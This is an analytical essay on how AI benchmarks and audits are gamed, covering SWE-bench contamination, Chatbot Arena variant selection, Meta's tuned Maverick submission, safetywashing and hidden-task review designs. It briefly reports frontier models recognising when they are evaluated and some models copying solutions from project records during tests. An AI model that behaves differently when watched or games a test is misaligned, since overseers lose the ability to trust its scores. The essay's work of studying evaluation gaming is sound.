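# How AI audits and certification criteria are gamed, and which review designs resist it

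## What goes wrong when a review criterion becomes a target?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly have to show that their systems meet review criteria, which are stated conditions such as a score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) or a clean report from an outside auditor. Nobody can measure safety or competence directly, so a criterion nearly always refers to something a reviewer can count. Developers can often raise the count without making the system safer or more competent, which is usually called gaming. The problem is much older than AI, and a car crash test from the 2010s is an example with unusually clear numbers.

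### A crash test on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, introduced its small overlap test in 2012. In the test, a car hits a barrier at 40 mph with only a quarter of its width, at the front corner, so that the crash bypasses the main front structure. IIHS tested and rated only the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers responded by changing the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then earned a good rating.

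IIHS then crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all had good ratings on the driver's side. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the poor one, the 2015 Toyota RAV4, the structure pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. Under their bumper covers, the RAV4 and the Nissan Rogue were visibly asymmetrical, and they had the most intrusion. The Subaru Forester and the Mazda CX-5 looked the same on both sides but still gave way more on the passenger's side. IIHS thought their makers had probably used a different material, or made it a few millimetres thicker, on the driver's side alone.

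Seven cars is a small sample, and IIHS acknowledged that two of the differences could be ordinary variation between tests, but Ford is a clearer case. *2018 Ford Escape Fails New Crash Test* reports that Ford strengthened the driver's side of the Escape from the 2017 model onwards but left the passenger's side as it was. IIHS introduced its passenger-side test in 2017, and the 2018 Escape earned a poor rating in it, according to The Truth About Cars' *Latest IIHS Crash Tests* (2018). Other makers did better. Five of the seven small SUVs in one round of the new test earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*, and none of the midsize cars in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) had a poor or marginal structure on the passenger's side. While IIHS tested only the driver's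 side, then, some makers built cars that protected the driver better than the passenger.

The makers did not cheat. David Zuby, then the institute's chief research officer, said that IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them fix more vehicles quickly, and drivers did get better protection. But buyers could no longer infer from a good rating that a car would protect both people in its front seats. A second comparison supports this reading, though it covers only two cars. IIHS also ran its older moderate overlap test, which covers 40 percent of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. IIHS engineer Becky Mueller pointed out that many models are sold worldwide, and that countries that drive on the left run the moderate test on the other side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, so makers had no such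 reason to build both sides alike.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

People often treat three statements of this problem from the social sciences as one. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that Goodhart meant genuine regularities, which held because of the institutions in place when the data were collected. When a central bank sees that two quantities move together and starts to steer by one of them, it changes the conditions under which they moved together. Goodhart's point is about inference, and it applies even when no one is dishonest.

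Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The number becomes less informative, and the activity it measures gets worse too. He gave the example of police forces under pressure over the share of crimes they solve, where both could happen. Officers could leave complaints off the books, and they could also reward a burglar with a lighter sentence for confessing to a string of old burglaries, some of which he may not have committed.

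The best-known wording came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised it in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities, a year after Keith Hoskin had put the thought in similar terms. Her version leaves out the mechanism and Goodhart's "tend to". Taken literally, it is too strong, because after 2012 the small overlap test was still a good measure of how well a car protected its driver. From here on, Goodhart's law means the weaker, more defensible claim that a measure becomes less informative once people are rewarded for moving it.

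Some further terms help to locate where the information goes missing. A proxy is something measurable that stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly, as inches of intrusion stand in for the safety of the person in the seat. An audit is an examination of a system or company against stated criteria, with a report to someone who relies on the result; the company under examination is the auditee. In certification an authorised body formally states that the auditee has met the criteria. (The IIHS ratings are not certificates in this strict sense, but the institute's safety awards give a maker the same kind of reason to pass.)

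Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality it claims to measure. Manheim argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) that a valid measure must be causally connected to that quality, not just correlated with it. His example is a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so grades them on how many questions they ask. The students will ask more questions, but the class may well learn less. AI reviewers seldom establish that their measures are valid. Truong and Koyejo observe in *AI Measurement Science* that decisions to deploy or govern AI systems rest on measurements whose quality people rarely examine.

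An AI company's market access, sales and public standing can now depend on a result obtained before release. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* describes a system of oversight in which evaluations certify safety and legal compliance before release. The European Union's AI Act sorts systems into risk categories with different legal duties, and provides for high-risk systems to be assessed before they reach the market and monitored afterwards. Companies that buy AI tools want ratings they can compare. In September 2026, six American technology companies accepted outside auditors in a voluntary accord with the White House. There is less evidence from after release. A March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* summarises, found that far more money and attention go to assessment before release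 than to how systems perform in use.

### Four ways for a score and a quality to part

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a problem that closely resembles an AI review. A regulator cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy, so it sets a threshold and admits whatever scores above it. The paper distinguishes four mechanisms by which the proxy and the goal can diverge. The AI cases below are illustrations unless a source is cited.

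In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose an agency tests twenty models on 200 dangerous requests and approves the one that refuses the most. That model is probably good, but it was probably also lucky in which requests the agency picked. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that only an exact measure avoids this problem.

In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relation to the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary models, those that refuse a larger share of dangerous requests may well be better at recognising danger. Near a refusal rate of 100 percent this can stop being true, because the simplest way to get there is to refuse almost everything, including harmless questions. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change can be sharp and can't be seen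 in data from the ordinary range.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone acts on a proxy that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of automated graders used in place of a better judge of answers, gives a hypothetical example. Suppose long answers tend to be good because informative answers tend to be long. A grader trained on such answers may learn to reward length. A developer who optimises against that grader gets longer answers that are no better, even without intending to game it.

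The fourth mechanism, adversarial Goodhart, needs a second party with its own aims. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, an incentive leads the party under review to find and change some other cause of the score, one that was constant or unobserved when the regulator chose the measure. In a safety test, familiarity with the questions can become such a cause, because it starts to affect scores greatly once a developer has trained a model on the expected answers. The carmakers exploited a similar cause when they chose which side to strengthen. The 2022 study of automated graders set the adversarial case aside because its models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy themselves. That reason has weakened, since Issues in Science and Technology reports direct evidence that frontier models can recognise when they are being evaluated.

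### How much of a high score is real

In the regressional case, a system's score is M = G + ξ, where G is its quality and ξ is the error, each measured as a difference from its average. Suppose quality and error are independent and normally distributed, with the same variance (spread). A system that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point above average in quality, because half of the difference is expected to come from error.

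Quality and error have identical distributions here, so there is no ground for crediting one with more of the score than the other. Their expected values, given the score, must be equal, and they must add up to 2. Each is therefore 1. The best estimate is that the system is 1 point better than average, and that the other point is luck. More generally, if quality has variance a and error has variance b, the expected quality of a system that scores m is

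E[G | M = m] = m · a / (a + b).

A longer or more careful test reduces b. If b falls to a third of a, then 1.5 of the 2 points are real.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because a reviewer who knows a and b can apply the formula and discount every score. If the error is equally large for every system, the discount does not change the ranking. But the reviewer will usually have estimated b before anything depended on the test, and b grows once developers start exploiting the error to raise their scores. If b reaches three times a, the same 2-point lead is worth only half a point, and a reviewer who still uses the old discount credits the system with a full point. This illustrates Goodhart's original point that a regularity can be real but hold only under the conditions in which it was measured.

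Everything so far assumes bell curves, and that assumption matters a great deal for the highest scores. A bell curve has a light tail, which means extreme values become rare very quickly. A very high score therefore almost always takes some quality and some error. With a heavy tail, extreme values are far less rare, and one enormous error can account for an entire score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, showed that when the error's tail is heavy enough, and heavier than the quality's, score and quality become negatively correlated among the top scorers. With normally distributed error, they found only a very weak effect.

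Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent and studied what happens as the pass mark rises without limit. When both follow bell curves and quality varies more than error, the correlation between score and quality among the systems that pass shrinks towards zero, but their expected quality keeps rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this result benign. If quality has a light tail and an independent error has a heavy one, expected quality stalls below its maximum however high the pass mark goes.

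Their most pessimistic result comes from a single constructed example, in which the error has a heavy tail and the lowest-quality systems tend to have the largest errors. As the pass mark rises, the expected quality of the systems that pass falls towards zero, the lowest possible value. With a shape parameter of 3, doubling an already high pass mark cuts that expected quality to about a quarter of its previous value.

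These are theorems about a model. Real benchmarks usually stop at 100 percent, so no pass mark can rise without limit, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave open how common heavy tails are in practice. Still, the constructed example closely resembles memorisation of test answers, which puts a very large error in a model's score and most benefits the developers with the weakest systems. The benign case counts against the claim in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* that every metric inevitably decays under enough optimisation, if decay means becoming useless. A test can lose its power to rank the best systems and still keep out the bad ones. Whether it does depends on the errors it lets through, which a reviewer can investigate.

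### Gaming, improvement and fraud

A score can rise because the system improved or because of gaming. Gaming raises the measured result without a matching gain in the quality it stands for, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. It differs from fraud, which requires deceit. A carmaker that reinforces only the side of a car that a crash test hits, and says nothing false about the other side, games the test without deceiving anyone. A company that forged a certificate for a system good enough to earn one would commit fraud without gaming anything. Volkswagen did both when its engineers wrote software that detected an official emissions test and changed how the car ran during it.

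Training on what the test covers is the hard case to judge, because it can be either improvement or gaming. Two developers might both obtain a public list of 500 dangerous requests that a safety review will use. One trains its model to refuse those 500. The other uses the list to work out which kinds of danger worry the reviewers, writes thousands of new requests of those kinds, and trains its model on all of them. Both models may score 100 percent, so reviewers cannot tell them apart by score. They can tell them apart by testing fresh requests of the same kinds, because the second model's improvement should carry over to those requests and the first model's may not. This is the reason for a held-out test, which uses material that the developer has not seen and cannot train on.

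In one of Campbell's examples, private contractors in Texarkana, in the United States, were paid to teach children who had fallen behind at school, and the amount depended on each pupil's gain in test scores. An outside evaluator discovered that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that one test. Most people thought this scandalous, but people continued to disagree about whether it would have been acceptable to coach the children on similar questions from other tests.

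The contractors' defence is a weak excuse, but it exposes a gap in the terms on which they were hired. People who allege gaming are comparing the score with some further quality, and if the agreement names only the score, the auditee can say that it delivered what the other side asked for. The small overlap test had a milder form of the same gap. Until IIHS began rating the passenger's side, it left carmakers to decide whether the rating stood for protection of the driver or of everyone in the front seats. Strengthening only the driver's side was a real improvement under the first reading, but gamed the test under the second.

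## How have developers raised benchmark scores without building better systems?

A benchmark score can rise in four ways without the system improving much. The first is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. The Texarkana contractors knew they were teaching the answers, but an AI developer can do so unknowingly, because it trains its models on vast amounts of internet text that often includes published test questions. A developer can also train a model narrowly for the kind of task in the benchmark, submit many versions and publish only the best result, or enter a version tuned to please the judges and release a different one. Each puts a different error into the score, so a fix for one may do nothing about the others.

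### Contamination

A model that has seen a question with its answer may recall the answer instead of working it out. Its score then reflects ability on some questions and memory on others, and nobody can tell from the total how much comes from each. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early example in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and none of ten recent ones. Chance can't plausibly explain that difference, though the recent problems may also have been harder.

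The evidence is more direct for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI put together in 2024. Each task starts from a problem reported in one of 12 public Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. The human programmer's fix is also public, and developers commonly train models on code from such projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of what models remembered from the benchmark. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the human fix and the tests for each task, and let it question three other models over 15 turns. All three (GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) reproduced specific details of some tasks. Gemini returned the exact code change for a task, with line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. Claude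 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5 could have leaked the answers in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for leaks.

These probes show that the models had seen particular tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, which gives a rough idea of the effect. OpenAI documents evidence of memory for only one of them. The tests for that task required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it. If memory explained all 31 solutions, it would account for 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task benchmark. The best published score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent.

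### Faulty tests are a different problem

Programming tasks that are almost impossible usually have faulty tests, a problem unrelated to training data. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each. The audit found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required a specific detail of the solution, such as a function name missing from the description. In 18.8 percent, they checked for features that the description did not request.

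The 59.4 percent applies only to the 138 difficult tasks. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Still, three experts had approved each of the 500 in 2024, when OpenAI selected them from 1,699 candidates to exclude tasks with such faults.

Contamination raises scores, whereas an overly strict test lowers the score of a model that solves the task properly. When a test demands something that the task description leaves out, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where a better programmer without that memory fails. Near the top of the ranking, such tasks may reward having seen the fix more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, and Epoch AI, a research institute that runs the benchmark itself, now labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

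OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI had found less contamination in it, and no model could recite a complete fix. Later in 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). Engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249 (34.1 percent).

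This second audit looked at faulty tasks rather than contamination, but its numbers suggest that broken tasks don't only lower scores. If the engineers are right, 482 tasks were sound. A model that scores 80.3 percent has passed about 587 tasks, so at least 105 of those must have been broken. Some probably had tests that checked too little and let incomplete solutions through. The engineers gave that as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, so at least 36 passes need another explanation. Models may have guessed the unstated requirements, or they may have found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. This copying happens during the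 test, so it is not contamination, and a developer could not prevent it by cleaning the training data.

A change in marking rules can also raise a score when nobody has changed the model or gamed the test, as happened with Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Artificial Analysis at first rejected multiple-choice answers that Scout worded as "The best answer is A". When it began to accept them, Scout rose from 36 to 43 on the company's index, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

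### Training for the kind of question

A developer that has never seen the test questions can still train for questions like them. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that began in 2023. A visitor types in a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system i a strength π and sets the probability that i beats j at

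P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j).

LMArena reports each model's strength on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 percent of the votes that aren't ties.

Visitors ask new questions every day, so the Arena should be hard to train for. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined whether it is. They combined public vote records, the leaderboard's history, about 5,800 votes they collected by crawling the site, and nearly 200,000 requests that visitors had sent to models made by the company Cohere. The data covered about 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

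The Arena's questions are less fresh than they seem. Of the requests that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 percent were repeated word for word in January, or 9 percent counting near-duplicates. A developer that runs its own model for the Arena sees every request sent to that model, so the large companies collect the most. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9 percent.

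"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the effect of training on Arena data with three copies of a small Cohere model, identical except that Arena data made up none, 30 percent or 70 percent of the final training material. Each copy was compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 requests drawn from the Arena, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copies won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of the time. The paper's best-known figure, 112 percent, is the relative gain in win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, since (49.9 − 23.5) / 23.5 ≈ 1.12. It does not measure the effect of submitting many variants of a model, a practice for which the paper is also the main source.

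LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that ArenaHard is a static test with an AI judge and no human votes, so a gain on it is not a gain on the Arena. That is correct, but Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the Arena's (a correlation of 98.6 percent). That correlation holds across existing models and may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, for the reason Goodhart gave about monetary policy. The experiment therefore makes a gain on the real leaderboard likely but does not establish its size.

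The trained copies did get better at the kind of questions asked on the Arena, at least in GPT-4o's judgement. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, they scored 66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent, so the training brought no gain there. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that a model fits the peculiarities of its training material rather than learning the wider skill. One knowledge test is weak evidence for that, because training on chat data would not be expected to teach a model much academic knowledge. It is safer to conclude that the gain was narrow. A developer could fairly advertise the model as a better chatbot for people like the Arena's visitors, but not as a better model in general.

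### The best of 27

LMArena also lets developers test unreleased models under anonymous names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta and 10 from Google on the main leaderboard in the period leading up to Llama 4. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for images. Developers learned each variant's score and could release the one they preferred, while the other scores stayed private.

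This raises the published score even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests n variants that share the same true level G, and each measured score is off by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. Any single variant has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring more than 2σ above G. The chance that all 27 stay below that line is 0.977 multiplied by itself 27 times, or about 54 percent, so there is a 46 percent chance that at least one gets over it. On average the top score is

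E[best of n] = G + c · σ,

where c depends only on n and is almost exactly 2.0 for 27 variants. The developer has improved nothing and can expect a score two standard deviations too high.

How much a developer gains by picking the best of many variants depends on σ, the standard deviation of the random error in each score, and the two sides' figures give different estimates of it. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If those margins are the usual 95 percent intervals, σ was about 11 points. LMArena calculates that picking the best of 50 variants adds around 11 points when each has 3,000 votes, which implies a σ of about 5.

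| Variants tested | Expected excess, in σ | In points, if σ = 5 | In points, if σ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

An excess of 10 to 22 points would be a small difference in quality, since a model 22 points ahead wins only about 53 percent of decided votes. But it can move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard, and four other models stood between the two identical copies. LMArena replied that the copies' margins overlap and that nothing suggests a real difference between them. That is true, but a developer allowed to keep the higher score would still have gained 17 points from noise, which is why selection works.

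The paper's simulation is weaker evidence. According to its summary, ten variants add about 100 points, but according to the body, 20 variants add about 50. LMArena points out that Singh and colleagues chose the spread of the simulated scores. By the formula above, the two results would need spreads of about 65 and 27 points, far more than the error in either side's real measurements. Spreads that wide make sense only if the variants also differ in quality, in which case part of the gain is real. The previous section's formula gives the proportion. This is the best argument for LMArena's defence that the Arena helps developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues also tested two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1097 and 1059 with nine other models ranked between them, but nobody can tell how much of the 38-point difference was luck.

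No one outside Meta and LMArena knows how much Meta gained from testing variants privately. Singh and colleagues could count the private variants but never saw their final scores. They documented that Meta had the opportunity to select its best-scoring variant, and they used Cohere's models to measure how much such selection could raise a score.

LMArena's first public answer was that it publishes a score only for the model that the developer releases. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, objected that this misses the point. The rule does not prevent selection if the developer uses the scores to choose which model to release. LMArena's longer reply is better. It argues that the excess score from selection vanishes as visitors keep voting after the release. The excess does shrink, but how fast depends on how the operator counts votes. If 3,000 new votes are added to the 3,000 used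 to select the model, about half of the excess remains. It disappears at once only if the operator discards the old votes.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories and inferred that only some developers knew of the option. LMArena says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that Cohere itself had nine models tested before release in early 2025. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), every developer may test several variants, and LMArena marks pre-release scores as preliminary until enough fresh votes come in. The policy does not include the paper's first recommendation, which was to make developers disclose the variants they withdrew.

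Readers could discount for selection themselves if they knew the error in the scores and the number of attempts, but they seldom know even the error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of research on AI evaluation, cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### A version tuned for the voters

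In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and announced a score of 1417 on the Arena, which ranked second. The score came from a different version of the model than the one people could download. Meta's materials called the tested model an "experimental chat version" and said that the company had optimised it "for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

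LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental Maverick's contests. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The Decoder reports that it fell from second place to fifth when the leaderboard corrected for length and formatting, and that the standard Maverick ranked 32nd once LMArena had tested it. The 30-place gap may overstate the difference between the two versions, because neighbouring models often had very similar scores. The experimental version also stayed near the top after the correction, so its style probably did not account for all of its advantage.

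Unlike the luckiest of 27 equal variants, this version could have kept its place through any number of fresh votes, because visitors really did prefer its answers. The trouble was that the score belonged to a different product. Fresh votes cure a lucky score, but here the only cure was to test the model that the public would get. (A system can also behave differently in a test and in use without any swap, which is a problem for a later section.)

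According to The Verge, the Arena's rules did not explicitly forbid what Meta did. LMArena said that Meta had misread its policy and "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. LMArena also promised to tighten the policy. Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied a rumour that the company had trained the models on test sets. He attributed their uneven performance to early technical problems with running them.

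Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* has a fuller quotation, in which he says that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". LeCun was leaving to start his own company, so he was not a neutral witness. But if he is right, no single system available to customers achieved all of Meta's published scores.

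### Safety scores that rise with general capability

A safety score can also mislead because it may rise when a developer makes a model more capable without doing any work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) tested how common this was by combining dozens of models' results on standard capability benchmarks into one general score, then checking how closely various safety benchmarks followed it.

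"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests its grasp of moral judgements. A model that knows more will tend to do better on both. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models looked more dangerous. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting progress in capability as progress in safety. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still measure a real improvement, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better in that respect. But a developer can't cite the higher score as evidence of separate work on safety.

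Those correlations describe the models of 2024 and may not hold for current ones. Two years later, after reviewing 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban still described the relationship between capability scores and robust safety as "under-characterized". They found no broad safety protocol that evaluators had applied consistently across leading models. Companies differ in the attacks they test against, the number of attempts they allow and the judges they use, so even a real difference in safety is hard to detect from their published results. They recommend reporting capability and safety separately rather than as one figure.

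### What an inflated score reveals about intent

An inflated score alone is very little evidence of whether the developer meant to inflate it. OpenAI found contamination in its own models and those of two competitors, on a benchmark built from public code that developers commonly use for training. A model can recite a fix from such a benchmark because someone deliberately put the test into the training data or because nobody took enough care to keep it out, and the recitation is the same either way.

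Leaderboard patterns are only slightly more informative. Singh and colleagues point out that Google took first place on the Arena on November 14, 2024, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google regained it on the 21st. They doubt that one developer could do this without testing several variants at once. That is plausible, but they also describe an innocent reason for such testing. Developers usually finish training with several candidates, each better at different tasks, and have to choose one. A company that picks the top scorer in good faith gets the same two standard deviations of luck as a company that set out to exploit them.

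Maverick is the exception because the evidence of intent comes from Meta's own statement that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. The tuning was therefore deliberate, but this does not show that Meta meant to deceive anyone, since it disclosed the different version, though not prominently. Even less does it show that Meta trained on test questions. To settle questions like these, an investigator would need records of the training data, the scores of the variants that the developer withdrew, and staff messages about which variant to submit. A reviewer who only has to decide how far to trust a score still needs the training records and the withdrawn scores, but not the messages.

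## Does keeping the test secret or random stop developers from training for it?

A reviewer who cannot see a developer's training records can instead try to make training for the test pointless. Secret questions deal with contamination, because a model cannot memorise questions its developer never had. But a developer can still train for a kind of question without seeing the questions, as the Chatbot Arena experiment showed, and secrecy does little to prevent this if the kind is easy to guess. Choosing the kinds of question at random might do more. Theorists have proved that it can under certain assumptions, though so far only simulated developers have behaved as the theory predicts.

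### A game with hidden tasks

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, model a review as a game between an evaluator and one developer. (The paper's footer names NeurIPS 2026, but that alone doesn't show that the conference accepted it.) A task is a kind of work, such as answering medical questions in Spanish, and the score on it is the model's true accuracy at that work, so memorising test questions cannot raise it. The evaluator wants a model that does well at every task people will use it for, but the evaluator and the developer each know only some of those tasks. Their lists may overlap, and some tasks are on neither.

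The evaluator first announces how it will pick tasks and turn the results into a score. The developer then trains a model knowing that rule. Finally, the evaluator picks the tasks and publishes the score, which is all the developer cares about.

Suppose the evaluator publishes a fixed list of four tasks. Work on a fifth task adds nothing to the score, so the developer will skip it if it takes any effort away from the four. Truong and colleagues prove that for any fixed list that leaves something out, there is a possible situation in which the developer's best choice is not the best model for society. This is a worst-case result, because the proof relies on a hypothetical fifth task that matters a great deal and calls for different work from the others. In practice, getting better at the four tasks may well help with the fifth.

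If the evaluator announces that it will draw one task at random from a secret list, the developer has to guess what the list contains. If it thinks the fifth task might be there, it has a reason to work on that task, even if the evaluator has never heard of it. The evaluator can then get work done that it could not have asked for, because the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

How well this works depends on how closely the developer's beliefs match real use. Let f(θ) be the score of model θ on task f, and let μ(f) be the task's share of real use. A model's value to society is then u(θ), the average of its scores weighted by μ. Let π(f) be the weight the developer gives to task f, in proportion to how likely it thinks the task is to be on the hidden list. The developer picks the model θ_M with the highest average score weighted by π. Truong and colleagues show that

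max u(θ) − u(θ_M) ≤ 4B · TV(μ, π).

The left side is the loss to society compared with the best possible model. B is the largest possible difference between two models on any single task. TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of |μ(f) − π(f)| over all tasks. TV is 0 when the developer's beliefs match real use exactly and 1 when they have nothing in common.

Suppose two tasks are equally common in use and scored from 0 to 100, so that B is 100. If the developer weights them 55 to 45, TV is 0.05 and the loss is at most 20 points. If the developer weights them 80 to 20, TV is 0.3 and the limit is 120 points, which is useless because no model can lose more than 100. The limit can be tightened. The best model for society, θ*, cannot have a higher average score weighted by π than θ_M, because the developer chose θ_M to maximise that average. The loss is therefore no greater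 than the sum of (μ(f) − π(f)) · (f(θ*) − f(θ_M)), which is at most 2B · TV. This lowers the limit for the 80 to 20 developer to 60 points.

Truong and colleagues assume that a developer assigns probabilities, π, to what the evaluator might test and maximises its expected score. The argument depends on π, and they acknowledge that such beliefs cannot always be measured. Secrecy alone does not make a developer spread its probabilities over many possible tests. A developer may reason that evaluators will mostly ask multiple-choice questions in English, because they usually have, and train for those. If it guesses correctly, hiding the list of tests gains the evaluator very little.

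The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer (2018) reached a similar result by studying rewards that depend on several performance indicators with hidden weights. If the person setting the rewards announces that the weights will be picked at random from two sets, the worker has to spread effort over all the indicators. According to the summary in an earlier paper on private benchmarks by Truong and colleagues, this can beat the best scheme with disclosed weights when the worker dislikes risk and knows more than the person setting the rewards about which tasks come easily. The condition about risk may not hold for AI companies, because a developer that can fail a review, retrain and come back next month has little reason to hedge.

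### What each round gives away

A test with one randomly drawn task is very noisy. If a model's scores have variance σ² across the evaluator's list of tasks, its average score on k randomly drawn tasks has a variance of about σ²/k, as long as k is much smaller than the number of tasks on the list. If the standard deviation across tasks is 20 points, the average is typically off by about 20 points with one task and about 6 with ten.

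The noise also increases how much a developer gains by submitting many variants and keeping the best score. If the evaluator draws fresh tasks for each of 27 equally good variants, the best score is expected to beat the average by two standard deviations, which is about 40 points on a one-task test and 13 on a ten-task test. A small random test therefore needs a limit on the number of attempts. The game does not include one because its developer submits one model per round.

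Drawing more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more of the list. In the repeated version of the game, the developer sees which tasks came up and revises its beliefs. If it has seen m tasks and there are N tasks in all, the loss is at most 4B · m/(m + N). The table gives this bound for N = 1,000 after 20 rounds.

| Tasks drawn per round (k) | Error in the score, if σ = 20 points | Tasks seen (m) | Limit on the loss |
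|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 points | 20 | 0.08B |
| 5 | 9 points | 100 | 0.36B |
| 10 | 6 points | 200 | 0.67B |
| 20 | 4 points | 400 | 1.14B |

These figures are upper limits, so the actual loss may be smaller. The last row is uninformative because the loss can never exceed B, and the limit becomes uninformative in any version of the game once m exceeds a third of N. The proof also assumes the worst case, in which the tasks that came up are no guide to real use. The leak does harm only to the extent that the evaluator's list is biased, because if the list were a fair sample of what people do with AI, the developer would learn from each round what matters.

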